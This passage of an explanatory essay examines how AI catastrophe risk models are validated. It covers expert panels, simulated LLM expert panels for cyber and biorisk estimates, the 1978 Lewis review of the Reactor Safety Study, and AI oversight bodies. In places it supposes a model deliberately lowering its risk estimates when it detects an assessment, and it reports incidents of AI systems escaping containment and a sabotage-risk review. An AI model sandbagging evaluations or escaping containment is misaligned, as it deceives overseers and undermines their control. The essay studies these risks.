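The experts disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion, so adding more experts would narrow it even if they disagreed just as much. With between 34 and 163 people answering, an interval of this width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of very roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

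The panel's membership may also have raised the estimates. The researchers sent 826 trackable invitations, and 163 recipients completed the survey. Most of the other panellists presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated the risks in their own field, which they may consider especially serious. A bigger panel recruited in the same way would have the same bias. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave chances of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for far worse disasters, with hundreds of millions of deaths.

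### Ranking risks inside a fixed list

The 24 categories came from an existing taxonomy, which MIT researchers had built by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The experts rated these categories without changing them, so their rankings depend on how the MIT researchers had grouped the risks.

"Dangerous capabilities", at the top of the table, is a very broad category. It covers deception, weapons design, hacking, persuasion and AI systems that copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. If a category with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe were split into two equal and independent parts, each part would have a chance of only about 10.6 per cent. Both would rank much lower, although the total risk would be the same. "Dangerous capabilities" also overlaps with the next category in the table. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system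 that helps someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

The definition of catastrophe has a similar effect. It treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as the same level of harm, which values each death at $100,000. xAI's definition of a catastrophe implied about $10 million per death, a hundred times as much. Risks that mainly cost money can therefore reach the top level much more easily than risks that mainly kill people. If cybercrime costs $200 billion a year, for instance, AI would only have to increase that by 10 per cent to reach $100 billion in extra losses over five years. An expert who added up losses over several years would have been answering a different question from one who imagined a single attack. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have had different routes to catastrophe in mind.

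They also asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, and the order changed. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The five highest risks by severity were nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

In one case, the experts' comments did expose a fault in the framework. One of the 24 categories was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale for measuring harm covered only effects on people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts wrote that they found the question hard to answer, and some said their low ratings reflected this confusion. The researchers left the category out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat it as unimportant. This was a reasonable fix, but it depended on experts raising the problem unprompted.

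The panel was never asked how the risks depend on each other, either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers against this calculation because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the panel did not estimate their joint probability. A government can't work out its total risk from a ranked list, because the list can leave out these correlations, which an actual risk model would have to include.

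MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, says that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The paper uses 10 per cent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and says that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. The panel's estimates are good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that 18 risks, rather than 10 or 24, are above a meaningful threshold.

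### Biological risk and a forecast that someone could check

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute put more specific questions to a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, and how that chance would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability.

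The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI systems and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 per cent.

Part of this forecast could be checked almost immediately, unlike most forecasts in this field. Most of the experts had not expected an AI system to match the virologists before 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the results suggested that a system available in 2025 had already done it. If so, most of the experts were wrong by at least five years about a capability in their own field.

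The error makes the 1.5 per cent figure harder to use, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Someone who expects a capability to arrive in the 2030s will probably assume that AI will have advanced in many other ways by then, and some of the added risk may come from those advances. If the capability arrives early, without those advances, the estimate may no longer apply. The forecasters would have to estimate the risk again, preferably stating which other abilities they were assuming.

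The epidemic forecasts themselves will take much longer to check. If the risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year it is still 86 per cent, so a decade without one would hardly help to choose between the two figures.

The institute chose the capabilities and safeguards in these questions, just as SaferAI chose its attack steps and the MIT team chose its categories. A search found no study in which an outside panel rebuilt or rejected the structure of an AI risk model.

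## Can panels of language models stand in for human experts?

Human panels are too slow and expensive to fill in more than a few risk models. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Few people also know both AI and the field where the harm would happen, and participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought that only such people could give meaningful estimates.

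Language models are far cheaper than human experts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes for $11. SaferAI itself used simulated experts for the eight cyber models its human panel did not cover, so most of its study's results depend on them.

### Building a simulated panel

Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi method closely, with a language model in every role. They first write personas, short descriptions of imaginary experts. Their cybersecurity panel has five: a defender with ten years' experience, a specialist who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model receives each persona in a separate prompt, along with the question, baseline and evidence a human expert would receive, and produces an estimate and a written rationale. Another copy of the model acts as mediator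 and summarises the estimates and arguments without recommending a value. The model then revises each persona's estimate, and the researchers average the results.

SaferAI also used five personas, all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran only one round, because a second did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

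Simulated panels have some advantages besides lower cost. A modeller can ask a language model each question without showing it its earlier answers, which a human expert can't simply forget. The modeller can also remove one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces affect the estimate.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody can observe most of the quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on scores they could check, those of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench (40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them) and CyberGym (1,507 flaws in open-source software). They hid one score at a time and had the panel predict it from the remaining scores and short descriptions of the agents.

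The predictions had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the real scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When the researchers removed all names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero or below, so the models were clearly using the evidence. The models also don't seem to have memorised the scores. In an expanded version of the paper, the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without supplying any other results, and their answers were off by 13 to 19 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 in the main test.

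The models' results are less impressive when compared with simpler methods. On Cybench and CyberGym, the only alternative was the average of all the other agents' scores. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest, so this average always has a correlation of −1 with the hidden score, and almost any sensible prediction would beat it. On BountyBench, the average for each type of task already had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the models.

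A larger limitation is that predicting a benchmark score mostly requires knowledge of AI products, such as which agent is newer or stronger, while estimating how many criminal groups would start using AI requires knowledge of criminals. Lorenz and Fritz accept this gap and treat the test as a necessary condition, so failing it would have disqualified the models, but passing it doesn't prove that the models' risk estimates are accurate.

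### Matching a human panel

Lorenz and Fritz then gave two models the questions from SaferAI's pilot, which asked about criminals who use an AI system to help develop malware. In the pilot, the averages of the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by 5.0 points, less than the human groups differed from each other, but it must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates and differed from Group A by 12.8 points.

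This match is weak evidence of accuracy. Nobody knows the right answers, and the human groups were tiny. The format also encouraged answers that rose steadily from the 25 per cent baseline. Someone who knew nothing about malware and answered 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent would have been 3.8 points from Group A, closer than GPT-5.1 was. Picking that series takes hindsight, but the example shows that a good match requires little knowledge of the subject.

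The models and the human groups differed most on the third task, where the models' estimates were between 51 and 61 per cent and the human groups' were 39 and 30 per cent. Some human experts had doubted this task's difficulty ranking, whereas the models' estimates were consistent with it.

Lorenz and Fritz call the human study independent, which is only partly right. Neither of them wrote the pilot or controlled its data, and SaferAI published it after both models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have copied its answers. But Fritz co-authored SaferAI's later cyber study, from which the personas are adapted, so their work was not an outside check on SaferAI's use of simulated experts.

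### Where human and simulated experts disagreed

In SaferAI's cyber study, a human panel and a simulated one both estimated the parameters of the ransomware model. Their estimates of the probability that each step would succeed were within 6 per cent of each other on average and never more than 15 per cent apart. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a known baseline and the 100 per cent ceiling leave little room to disagree. If the baseline is 60 per cent and two people pick numbers at random between 60 and 100, they will differ by only about 13 points on average.

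The panels disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage from an attack. The simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These differences multiply, so two estimates that are each 70 per cent lower make the total 91 per cent lower. The human panel expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total. But a few very high estimates may have raised the human average, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

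Another language model might have erred in the opposite direction. In the expanded version of their paper, Lorenz and Fritz also asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the ransomware questions. The table shows each panel's median final estimate for the most capable AI system in the study. The last row is approximate because it multiplies the two rows above it.

| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
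|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attacks each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply nearly 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's, yet both models' rationales listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market. A reader could not have predicted from these rationales which model would give the higher estimates.

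The simulated experts' estimates in the cyber study also differed less from one another than the human experts' did. The human panel's uncertainty range for total risk developed a longer upper tail as the AI system became more capable, while the simulated panel's range showed no clear pattern.

In two of the other scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that current AI systems reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this to rationales suggesting that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and to the model often giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

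A narrower range can lower the calculated risk even if the best guess rises. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the most likely baseline is 10 attacks a year, with a range of 5 to 100, which gives a mean of about 24. If a simulated expert then estimates that 11 attacks are most likely with AI, with a range of 8 to 15, the mean is about 11. The most likely number has risen by 10 per cent, but the mean has fallen by more than half.

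### Five personas, one model

Averaging helps because different people make different mistakes. Personas that run on the same language model may share most of their mistakes, in which case adding more of them achieves little. If every pair of estimates has errors with a correlation of 0.8, a panel of n personas is worth

n / (1 + 0.8 × (n − 1))

independent experts. Five personas are then worth about 1.2 experts, and a thousand are worth 1.25.

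The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably high. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialist personas with five identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates in the malware test changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than each persona's supposed expertise. But SaferAI found that a second round, a central part of that procedure, made little difference. The most likely explanation is that the estimates come mostly from the underlying language model, regardless of persona or procedure.

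The expanded paper describes a mistake that most of the simulated experts shared. The worksheet for the ransomware panel said that 30 per cent of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The correct input to the risk model was this average among those who pay, because the model accounted for the chance of payment separately, but the question asked for the average across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five personas started from about $165,000, which is 30 per cent of $550,000. This counts the chance of payment twice and makes the ransom less than a third of what it should be. After the researchers reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

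For Opus 4.1, the second round made the mistake worse. One persona had interpreted the question as intended and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the others, the persona's estimate fell to $275,000, and its rationale called the first figure an outlier. About half of the models' rationales across the two rounds cited the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6 per cent of the human experts' rationales. Only the second round included feedback, so nearly every simulated expert must have referred to it then.

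Modellers could reduce shared errors by combining language models from different developers. Here, that would have shown how uncertain the number of criminal groups was, but it would not have corrected the ransom estimate, because both models made the same mistake equally often. Human experts also share mistakes, as the Chernobyl modellers did, but none of the experts asked about the ransom made the mistake that eight of the ten personas made.

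### Training data and circularity

A language model's estimates also reflect its training data. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Selby and others, which found that such estimates were biased towards well-documented situations. This matters for cyber risk because attackers and victims rarely publish details of failed attacks. The training data probably include MITRE ATT&CK, from which SaferAI took its attack steps, so a language model's output is not an independent check on whether those steps are reasonable.

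The tests for memorised scores answer only part of this objection, because they can't detect assumptions that the language model and the framework took from the same source. The tests will also become harder to repeat, because newer models may have trained on the pilot, the cyber study and *Scalable Delphi*. Future comparisons will need unpublished human estimates.

Jackson and colleagues also warn of what they call "epistemic circularity", meaning that the systems estimating the risk are similar to the systems whose risk is in question. In the cyber study they were partly the same, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates and its Cybench score set the level that the study treated as the state of the art. A language model could misjudge how useful it would be to criminals, and a more capable one might detect that it was part of a risk assessment and deliberately give low estimates.

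The results so far don't point to deliberate underestimation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave low estimates for quantities, but Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave estimates much higher than the human experts'. SaferAI's prompt also described the attackers' AI as a hypothetical system that could solve certain tasks. Modellers could test for deliberate underestimation by repeating the question with one change, such as saying that the system came from the estimating model's own developer or from a competitor.

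Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems rule out simulated experts, but they say policymakers may trust them less than human experts even if the estimates are equally accurate. They recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight. That oversight would need to be stronger than SaferAI's, because a single reviewer looking for implausible values would probably miss estimates that each seem reasonable but are all somewhat too low.

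Lorenz and Fritz suggest that humans could estimate the most important parameters and language models could estimate the rest. In the ransomware model, that would mean having humans estimate the quantities, where the simulated panels were least reliable.

### Looking for missing causes

Experts can check a language model's suggestions about the structure of a risk model more easily than its numerical estimates. If the language model proposes that criminals might reach a company through its accountant's software, an expert can judge whether that route exists, but can't look up whether there will be 27 ransomware groups or 175.

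Lorenz and Fritz mention a 2025 study in which Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave a language model documents about a nuclear reactor and used it to identify risks. They concluded that its output served as "talking points" for human experts. This role is modest but useful because the experts can discard bad suggestions.

The ransomware comparison provides some indirect evidence from 2026. GPT-5.1 discussed whether the benchmark was relevant to the parameter in 47 per cent of its rationales, compared with 17 per cent for both the human experts and Opus 4.1. Group B in the pilot had raised a similar objection. But these comments were a poor guide to the estimates. Eleven features of the rationales, including this one, explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in estimated uplift after the researchers allowed for the panel and the question.

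In their reasoning on the ransom question, all five GPT-5.1 personas identified an inconsistency in the worksheet. It was a real fault in the framework, but the procedure called for an estimate, not a correction. Opus 4.1's reasoning also contained the two conflicting figures, but its written rationales did not, so a modeller who read only those would have missed the problem.

These results support using language models to look for faults in a risk model, but not to certify that it has none. Modellers could test language models the same way as human reviewers, by giving them copies of a risk model with parts removed. The modellers should count irrelevant suggestions as well as the omissions found, because a language model asked for missing causes will almost always suggest some.

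Simulated panels could also help test questions before a human panel meets. For about $11, SaferAI could have put its draft ransomware questions to five personas and looked for any they interpreted differently. The ransom question would have stood out, because one persona started from $550,000 and the other four from $165,000.

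## What makes a reviewer external, and what can outside review change?

A company that consults a panel of people or language models usually picks the members, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. An external reviewer is supposed to be free of that control. But people call many kinds of reviewers external, including consultants the company hired, so it helps to ask five separate questions about any review.

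1. Who selects and pays the reviewers?
2. What can they see?
3. Who decides what they examine?
4. Can they publish disagreements, including disagreements with each other?
5. Does anyone have to respond to their findings?

A review can be strong in one respect and weak in another. An academic who reads a published risk report has no obligations to the company but can't check where the report's numbers came from. An auditor with full access may have signed an agreement not to publish anything.

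### How a regulator chose its own critics

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated how often American nuclear reactors would have serious accidents and how much harm they would do. In its press release announcing the study, the NRC claimed that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, according to a policy statement its chairman later sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

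Critics objected to the calculations and to the way the NRC had summarised them. In March 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible committee in the House of Representatives, asked the NRC to bring in outsiders, including critics, to write a new summary. The NRC declined to rewrite the summary but agreed to a review. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reprints the letters that led to the reviewers' appointment, so readers can see in unusual detail how independent they were.

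Judging by how it was selected, the review group does not look independent. Saul Levine, the NRC's director of research, had played a central part in producing the study, and he approached Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to chair the review. The two then redrafted the group's charter and drew up the list of members. The seven members included Frank von Hippel, a well-known critic of the study, but also a manager from the power industry's research institute and a man who had directed the government's reactor safety research while the study was under way.

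In 1978, before the review was finished, Robert Budnitz, a member who later led the committee on earthquake hazard, accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on, arguing that Budnitz was honest, that the group was balanced as a whole, and that other members had stronger biases on both sides. Lewis also rejected the idea that only people with no experience of a subject are credible. That is a fair point in a small field, but readers can judge it only because Lewis put his letter in the report.

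The group did better on the other questions. The NRC first proposed that the group review other people's comments on the study and recent advances in method. Udall insisted on a clear account of what the study did and did not show, and four days later the NRC sent him a draft charter that included the study's achievements and limitations. The group met twelve times, took testimony from the industry and critics, and had full cooperation from the NRC's staff. Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence the group.

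### What the Lewis group accepted and criticised

Lewis and colleagues considered the basic method of fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to decide which accidents deserved most attention. The study had already helped with this by identifying a valve problem as the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one type of reactor. Operators had since dealt with the problem.

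They were much more critical of the study's numbers. They couldn't tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. For example, the study underestimated operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look too high. It also dealt inadequately with failures that share a common cause, which probably made the risk look too low. But Lewis and colleagues were certain the error ranges were too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much. In the television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed with him about this.

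One of the statistical faults was in the estimate of the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. The study had an upper and a lower bound a million times apart, and used their geometric mean. If the bounds were one in ten thousand and one in ten billion, for example, the geometric mean would be one in ten million, a thousand times lower than the upper bound. Lewis and colleagues objected that the lower bound was irrelevant to this kind of failure, so it had pulled the estimate down for no good reason.

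They also checked the study team's replies to earlier critics. The team had claimed that if radioactive strontium leaked into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues took the study's own figures, a leak of at least 100 curies a day into a river carrying about 370,000 litres a second, and worked it out:

100 ÷ (370,000 × 86,400) ≈ 0.000000003 curies per litre.

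This was about ten times the limit at the time. Anyone with the study's figures could have done this calculation, but the figures were hard to find. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and every member of the group had struggled to trace how it treated particular subjects.

The NRC had boasted of receiving more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. Lewis and colleagues thought many were worthless but also found that the study's staff had evaded good ones. One company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and reported that 34 remained in the final version. A large share of the people competent to review the study worked in the reactor industry, where, as Lewis and colleagues put it, "there were surely some inhibitions".

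The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) drew particular criticism. It was written for the public and answered questions such as "Can a nuclear power plant explode like an atom bomb?" It compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes, such as drowning, without giving proper weight to the cancers that would appear years later.

In a review that the NRC has kept, its own staff had earlier praised the draft as a breakthrough and called it "generally too conservative" about the probability of accidents, meaning that the true risk was probably lower. Unlike the staff, the Lewis group was unwilling, after a year's work, to say in which direction the study was wrong. The group had more time and a later version to work from, so the comparison isn't exact.

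The group recorded one disagreement among its members in a footnote, where von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. At the time, the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that ruled out only rates above about one in 100 per reactor per year, so any claim about a one-in-a-million accident rested entirely on calculation.

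### What the regulator did next

The NRC responded in January 1979, about four months after receiving the report.

| What the Lewis group found | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| The executive summary was misleading | Withdrew any past endorsement of it |
| The error ranges were much too narrow | Stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable |
| Peer review had been inadequate | Ordered a review of its own peer review practices |
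| The method was sound | Supported wider use of it in regulation |

The regulator's staff had to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study, and could no longer distribute the study without it. They also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study's figures. Anyone who compared nuclear risk with other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". This wording is very close to von Hippel's footnote, so the regulator seems to have adopted in its instructions a reservation that only one of the seven members had signed.

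This is a clear case of outside review changing an official conclusion, though the change was limited. The NRC gave up its claim to know the overall risk but did not offer a new estimate, and the review had not shown that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed. The group was only advisory, so the NRC could have ignored its report, but Udall had asked for the review and his committee was waiting for the result.

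Some of the change lasted. When the agency produced a successor to the study, its research office set up a formal committee of American and foreign experts in 1989 to review it, as the NRC recorded at the time. The NRC again chose the reviewers.

### Panels that assess AI in general

By late 2026, AI had several expert bodies of its own. They differ most in whether they can look at a particular company.

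The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members summarise existing research for governments, and they published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel has no role in inspecting companies, and neither does the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both could address whether a type of risk model has good evidence behind it, but they could not check the model a company actually uses.

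The EU's Scientific Panel is closer to enforcement. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and can alert the office to systemic risks. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a particular model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), the panel helped write questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after recent incidents in which their systems escaped containment. The office asked about every such breach and how the companies had changed their risk assessments as a result.

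| Body | Main work | Can it examine one company's risk model? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarising research for governments | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarising research on general-purpose AI | No |
| EU Scientific Panel | Advising the regulator and raising alerts | Indirectly, through the AI Office |

The EU panel resembles the Lewis group in one important way, since it advises an agency that can demand answers. But the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, and in November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control. Questions about incidents also cover much less than a review of a whole risk model, with its scenarios, causal links and numbers.

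### The dispute over the UN panel

A week after the UN panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it stays independent of companies or governments, so readers could not check whether it does. They did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

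One problem was that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. It also had not published its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review them in confidence. Disclosure matters here because some members have obvious ties to industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, noted that four of the forty members work primarily for large American technology companies.

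Governments are the other possible source of pressure. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative say over the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. They couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that left the panel's procedures open. He also reports that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues found that the secretariat was located in that office anyway, and that the office had its own policy agenda.

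Tucker and colleagues' criticism of how the UN panel handled disagreement is the most relevant to risk models. The panel presented a broad consensus and added that "no member endorses every point", so readers learn that members disagree, but not about what or by how much. Von Hippel stated his doubt in one sentence, and regulators could act on it. The panel could do the same for each disputed finding. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish the competing views and the basis for each, and to explain what counts as a consensus.

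They also noticed that the panel warned against relying on developers' own safety assessments, yet depended heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. The panel may have had little choice, because developers produce much of the evidence, but it could at least have marked which findings depended on these sources.

The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and EU grants help fund the group's research. The critics also wanted more attention to the everyday harms of existing AI and to laws such as the EU's. This is partly a disagreement about priorities, but their requests for declarations of interest and published reasoning are reasonable whatever one's priorities are.

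### Reviewing a particular developer

Under Europe's Code of Practice, providers of the most advanced models should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models for systemic risks. There are exceptions, such as when a provider searches early but cannot find a suitable evaluator. This is external review, but it mostly tests what the AI system can do. An evaluator could measure a system's hacking ability accurately without seeing how the company gets from that score to a conclusion about harm.

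The Code also makes providers assign four responsibilities for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning them. An assurance team can't replace outside review, because its members work for the company whose risk they assess, but a good one will catch mistakes, and probably faster than an outsider would.

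METR's work for Anthropic comes closer to what Lewis's group did. In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that one of its models would carry out sabotage. METR examined the company's argument as well as its test results. It agreed that the risk was very low, so the review did not change the conclusion, but its published criticisms showed readers which parts of the argument were weak. The review was also voluntary, and a company that invites reviewers can decide not to invite them again.

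In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to be present inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Evaluators working alongside the developers could see them choose a scenario, drop a cause from a model or change an estimate, decisions that may not show in a finished report. Reviewers of earthquake studies follow the work from the start for similar reasons. The embedded evaluators' independence will depend mostly on who can dismiss them and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

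In SaferAI's 2025 assessment, even the companies that scored best for third-party validation of their risk models had important gaps.

### Access against independence

Close access tends to weaken reviewers' independence, because they come to depend on the people who grant that access. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues wanted a firm rule that no organisation should audit a developer to which it had previously sold services. Otherwise, an evaluator that helped design a company's risk model would end up assessing its own work, and one that hoped for another contract might soften its criticism.

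Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random. Suppose that regulators approve ten organisations and draw one by lot for each review, with developers paying into a common fund. A developer could no longer choose the friendliest reviewer, and publishing harsh findings would not reduce an evaluator's chance of getting the next job. The scheme works only if all ten are competent. In a field with few qualified people, the draw might pick a team that knows too little about biology, for example, to find the weak points.

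A strict rule against past connections has the same drawback. It would have removed Budnitz and perhaps several others, since Lewis suspected that some members had NRC funding for their other research. A better rule would probably allow disclosed past ties but forbid reviewers from negotiating for a job with the organisation under review.

### Disclosure against misuse

Publishing a risk model in full would make it easy to check, but a detailed account of how an AI system could help someone make a weapon might also help a person who wanted to make one. Participants in the workshop therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which each audience's legal role and security clearance determine how much detail it receives. Tiered disclosure for a model of biological risk might look like this.

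| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Outline scenarios, main assumptions, overall range of risk and any dissent |
| Approved reviewers | The full structure, the parameter values and the experts' reasons |
| Authorised government bodies | Details that could help an attacker |

The drawback of tiers is that secrecy can also hide a bad calculation. Reviewers found the strontium error because they could see both the claim and the figures behind it. If only a few approved reviewers can see the figures, catching an error depends heavily on whether they have enough time and skill to check them. They should therefore be free to publish their conclusions, and to say that a company withheld something they needed.

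Companies may also keep quiet for fear of being sued, because a record of a danger they cannot yet fix could later be used against them in court. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that report such risks in good faith, and an independent body to receive the reports. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could use a report to escape responsibility for a danger it then ignored.

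### Broad membership against speed

A large panel with members from many countries and disciplines has a better claim to speak for more than one group, but it is slow. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, partly because governments and experts review several drafts. The UN's AI panel has to report every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, though the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny.

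Involving governments can weaken the findings as well as delay them. Workshop participants observed that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its projections have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and the states that host them would have similar reasons to prefer mild conclusions.

Small groups can still be slow. The Lewis group had only seven members and planned to finish within about six months of their first meeting, but the work took just over a year. At that pace, a review of an AI company's risk model might appear after the company had replaced the system it described. One answer is for a small team to review each company's risk model when a new system comes out, while a broad panel sets the standards for those reviews and examines some of them afterwards.

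### When outsiders make the same assumptions

A reviewer with no financial ties can still think like the people who built the model. Three of the seven members of Lewis's review group, including Lewis himself, had already worked together on a reactor safety study for the American Physical Society. The NRC had chosen all seven for their technical expertise, and they criticised the statistics most sharply.

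The reviewers were weaker on human error, which had a large effect on the study's results. They openly admitted that none of them had professional expertise in it. Several specialists they consulted thought the estimates were well done, but the reviewers acknowledged that nobody had reviewed this part in depth. They suspected that the study had given operators too little credit for controlling accidents, but also that it had missed some serious mistakes operators could make. In March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, operators at the Three Mile Island plant misread a small loss of coolant and made it much worse, and part of the reactor's core melted.

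The study left out sabotage because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. Lewis and colleagues also agreed with that decision, though they still considered sabotage an important issue. AI risk modellers spend much of their effort on this kind of probability, the chance that someone will deliberately try to cause harm. If they share the nuclear analysts' doubts, they should leave their main subject out of the calculation, and otherwise they can't cite the Lewis group's approval of fault trees as support for using them on attackers.

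More reviewers from the same background would not help much. Suppose a risk model has ten gaps. Each specialist in the field has a 60 per cent chance of spotting each of seven gaps, but has no reason from their training to look for the other three. Five such reviewers working independently would miss 3.1 gaps on average, and ten would still miss three. If one of the five were replaced by someone from another field, who would notice none of the first seven gaps but had a 60 per cent chance of spotting each of the other three, the average would fall to 1.4.

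An external reviewer for a model of AI-assisted cybercrime might be a police negotiator, an insurer who handles ransom claims or a criminologist. People who study AI risk for a living may agree too readily that the risk is large, just as a company's employees may agree too readily that it is small. A panel should include someone who doubts that the method works at all, as the Lewis group did with von Hippel, and let that person publish their reasons.

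## How can validation be checked when the harm has not happened?

When outside reviewers object to a risk model, someone has to find out whether the reviewers or the modellers are right. If the model covers a rare catastrophe, they can't expect to find out soon by waiting to see what happens. As with the epidemic forecasts, even ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help to choose between a low estimate and a much higher one, and by then the AI systems in the model would be long out of date. Agreement among experts doesn't settle the question either, because experts can err in the same direction, as most of the Chernobyl modellers did.

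Modellers can still test how a model behaves, or check parts of it against things that do happen.

### Changing the inputs

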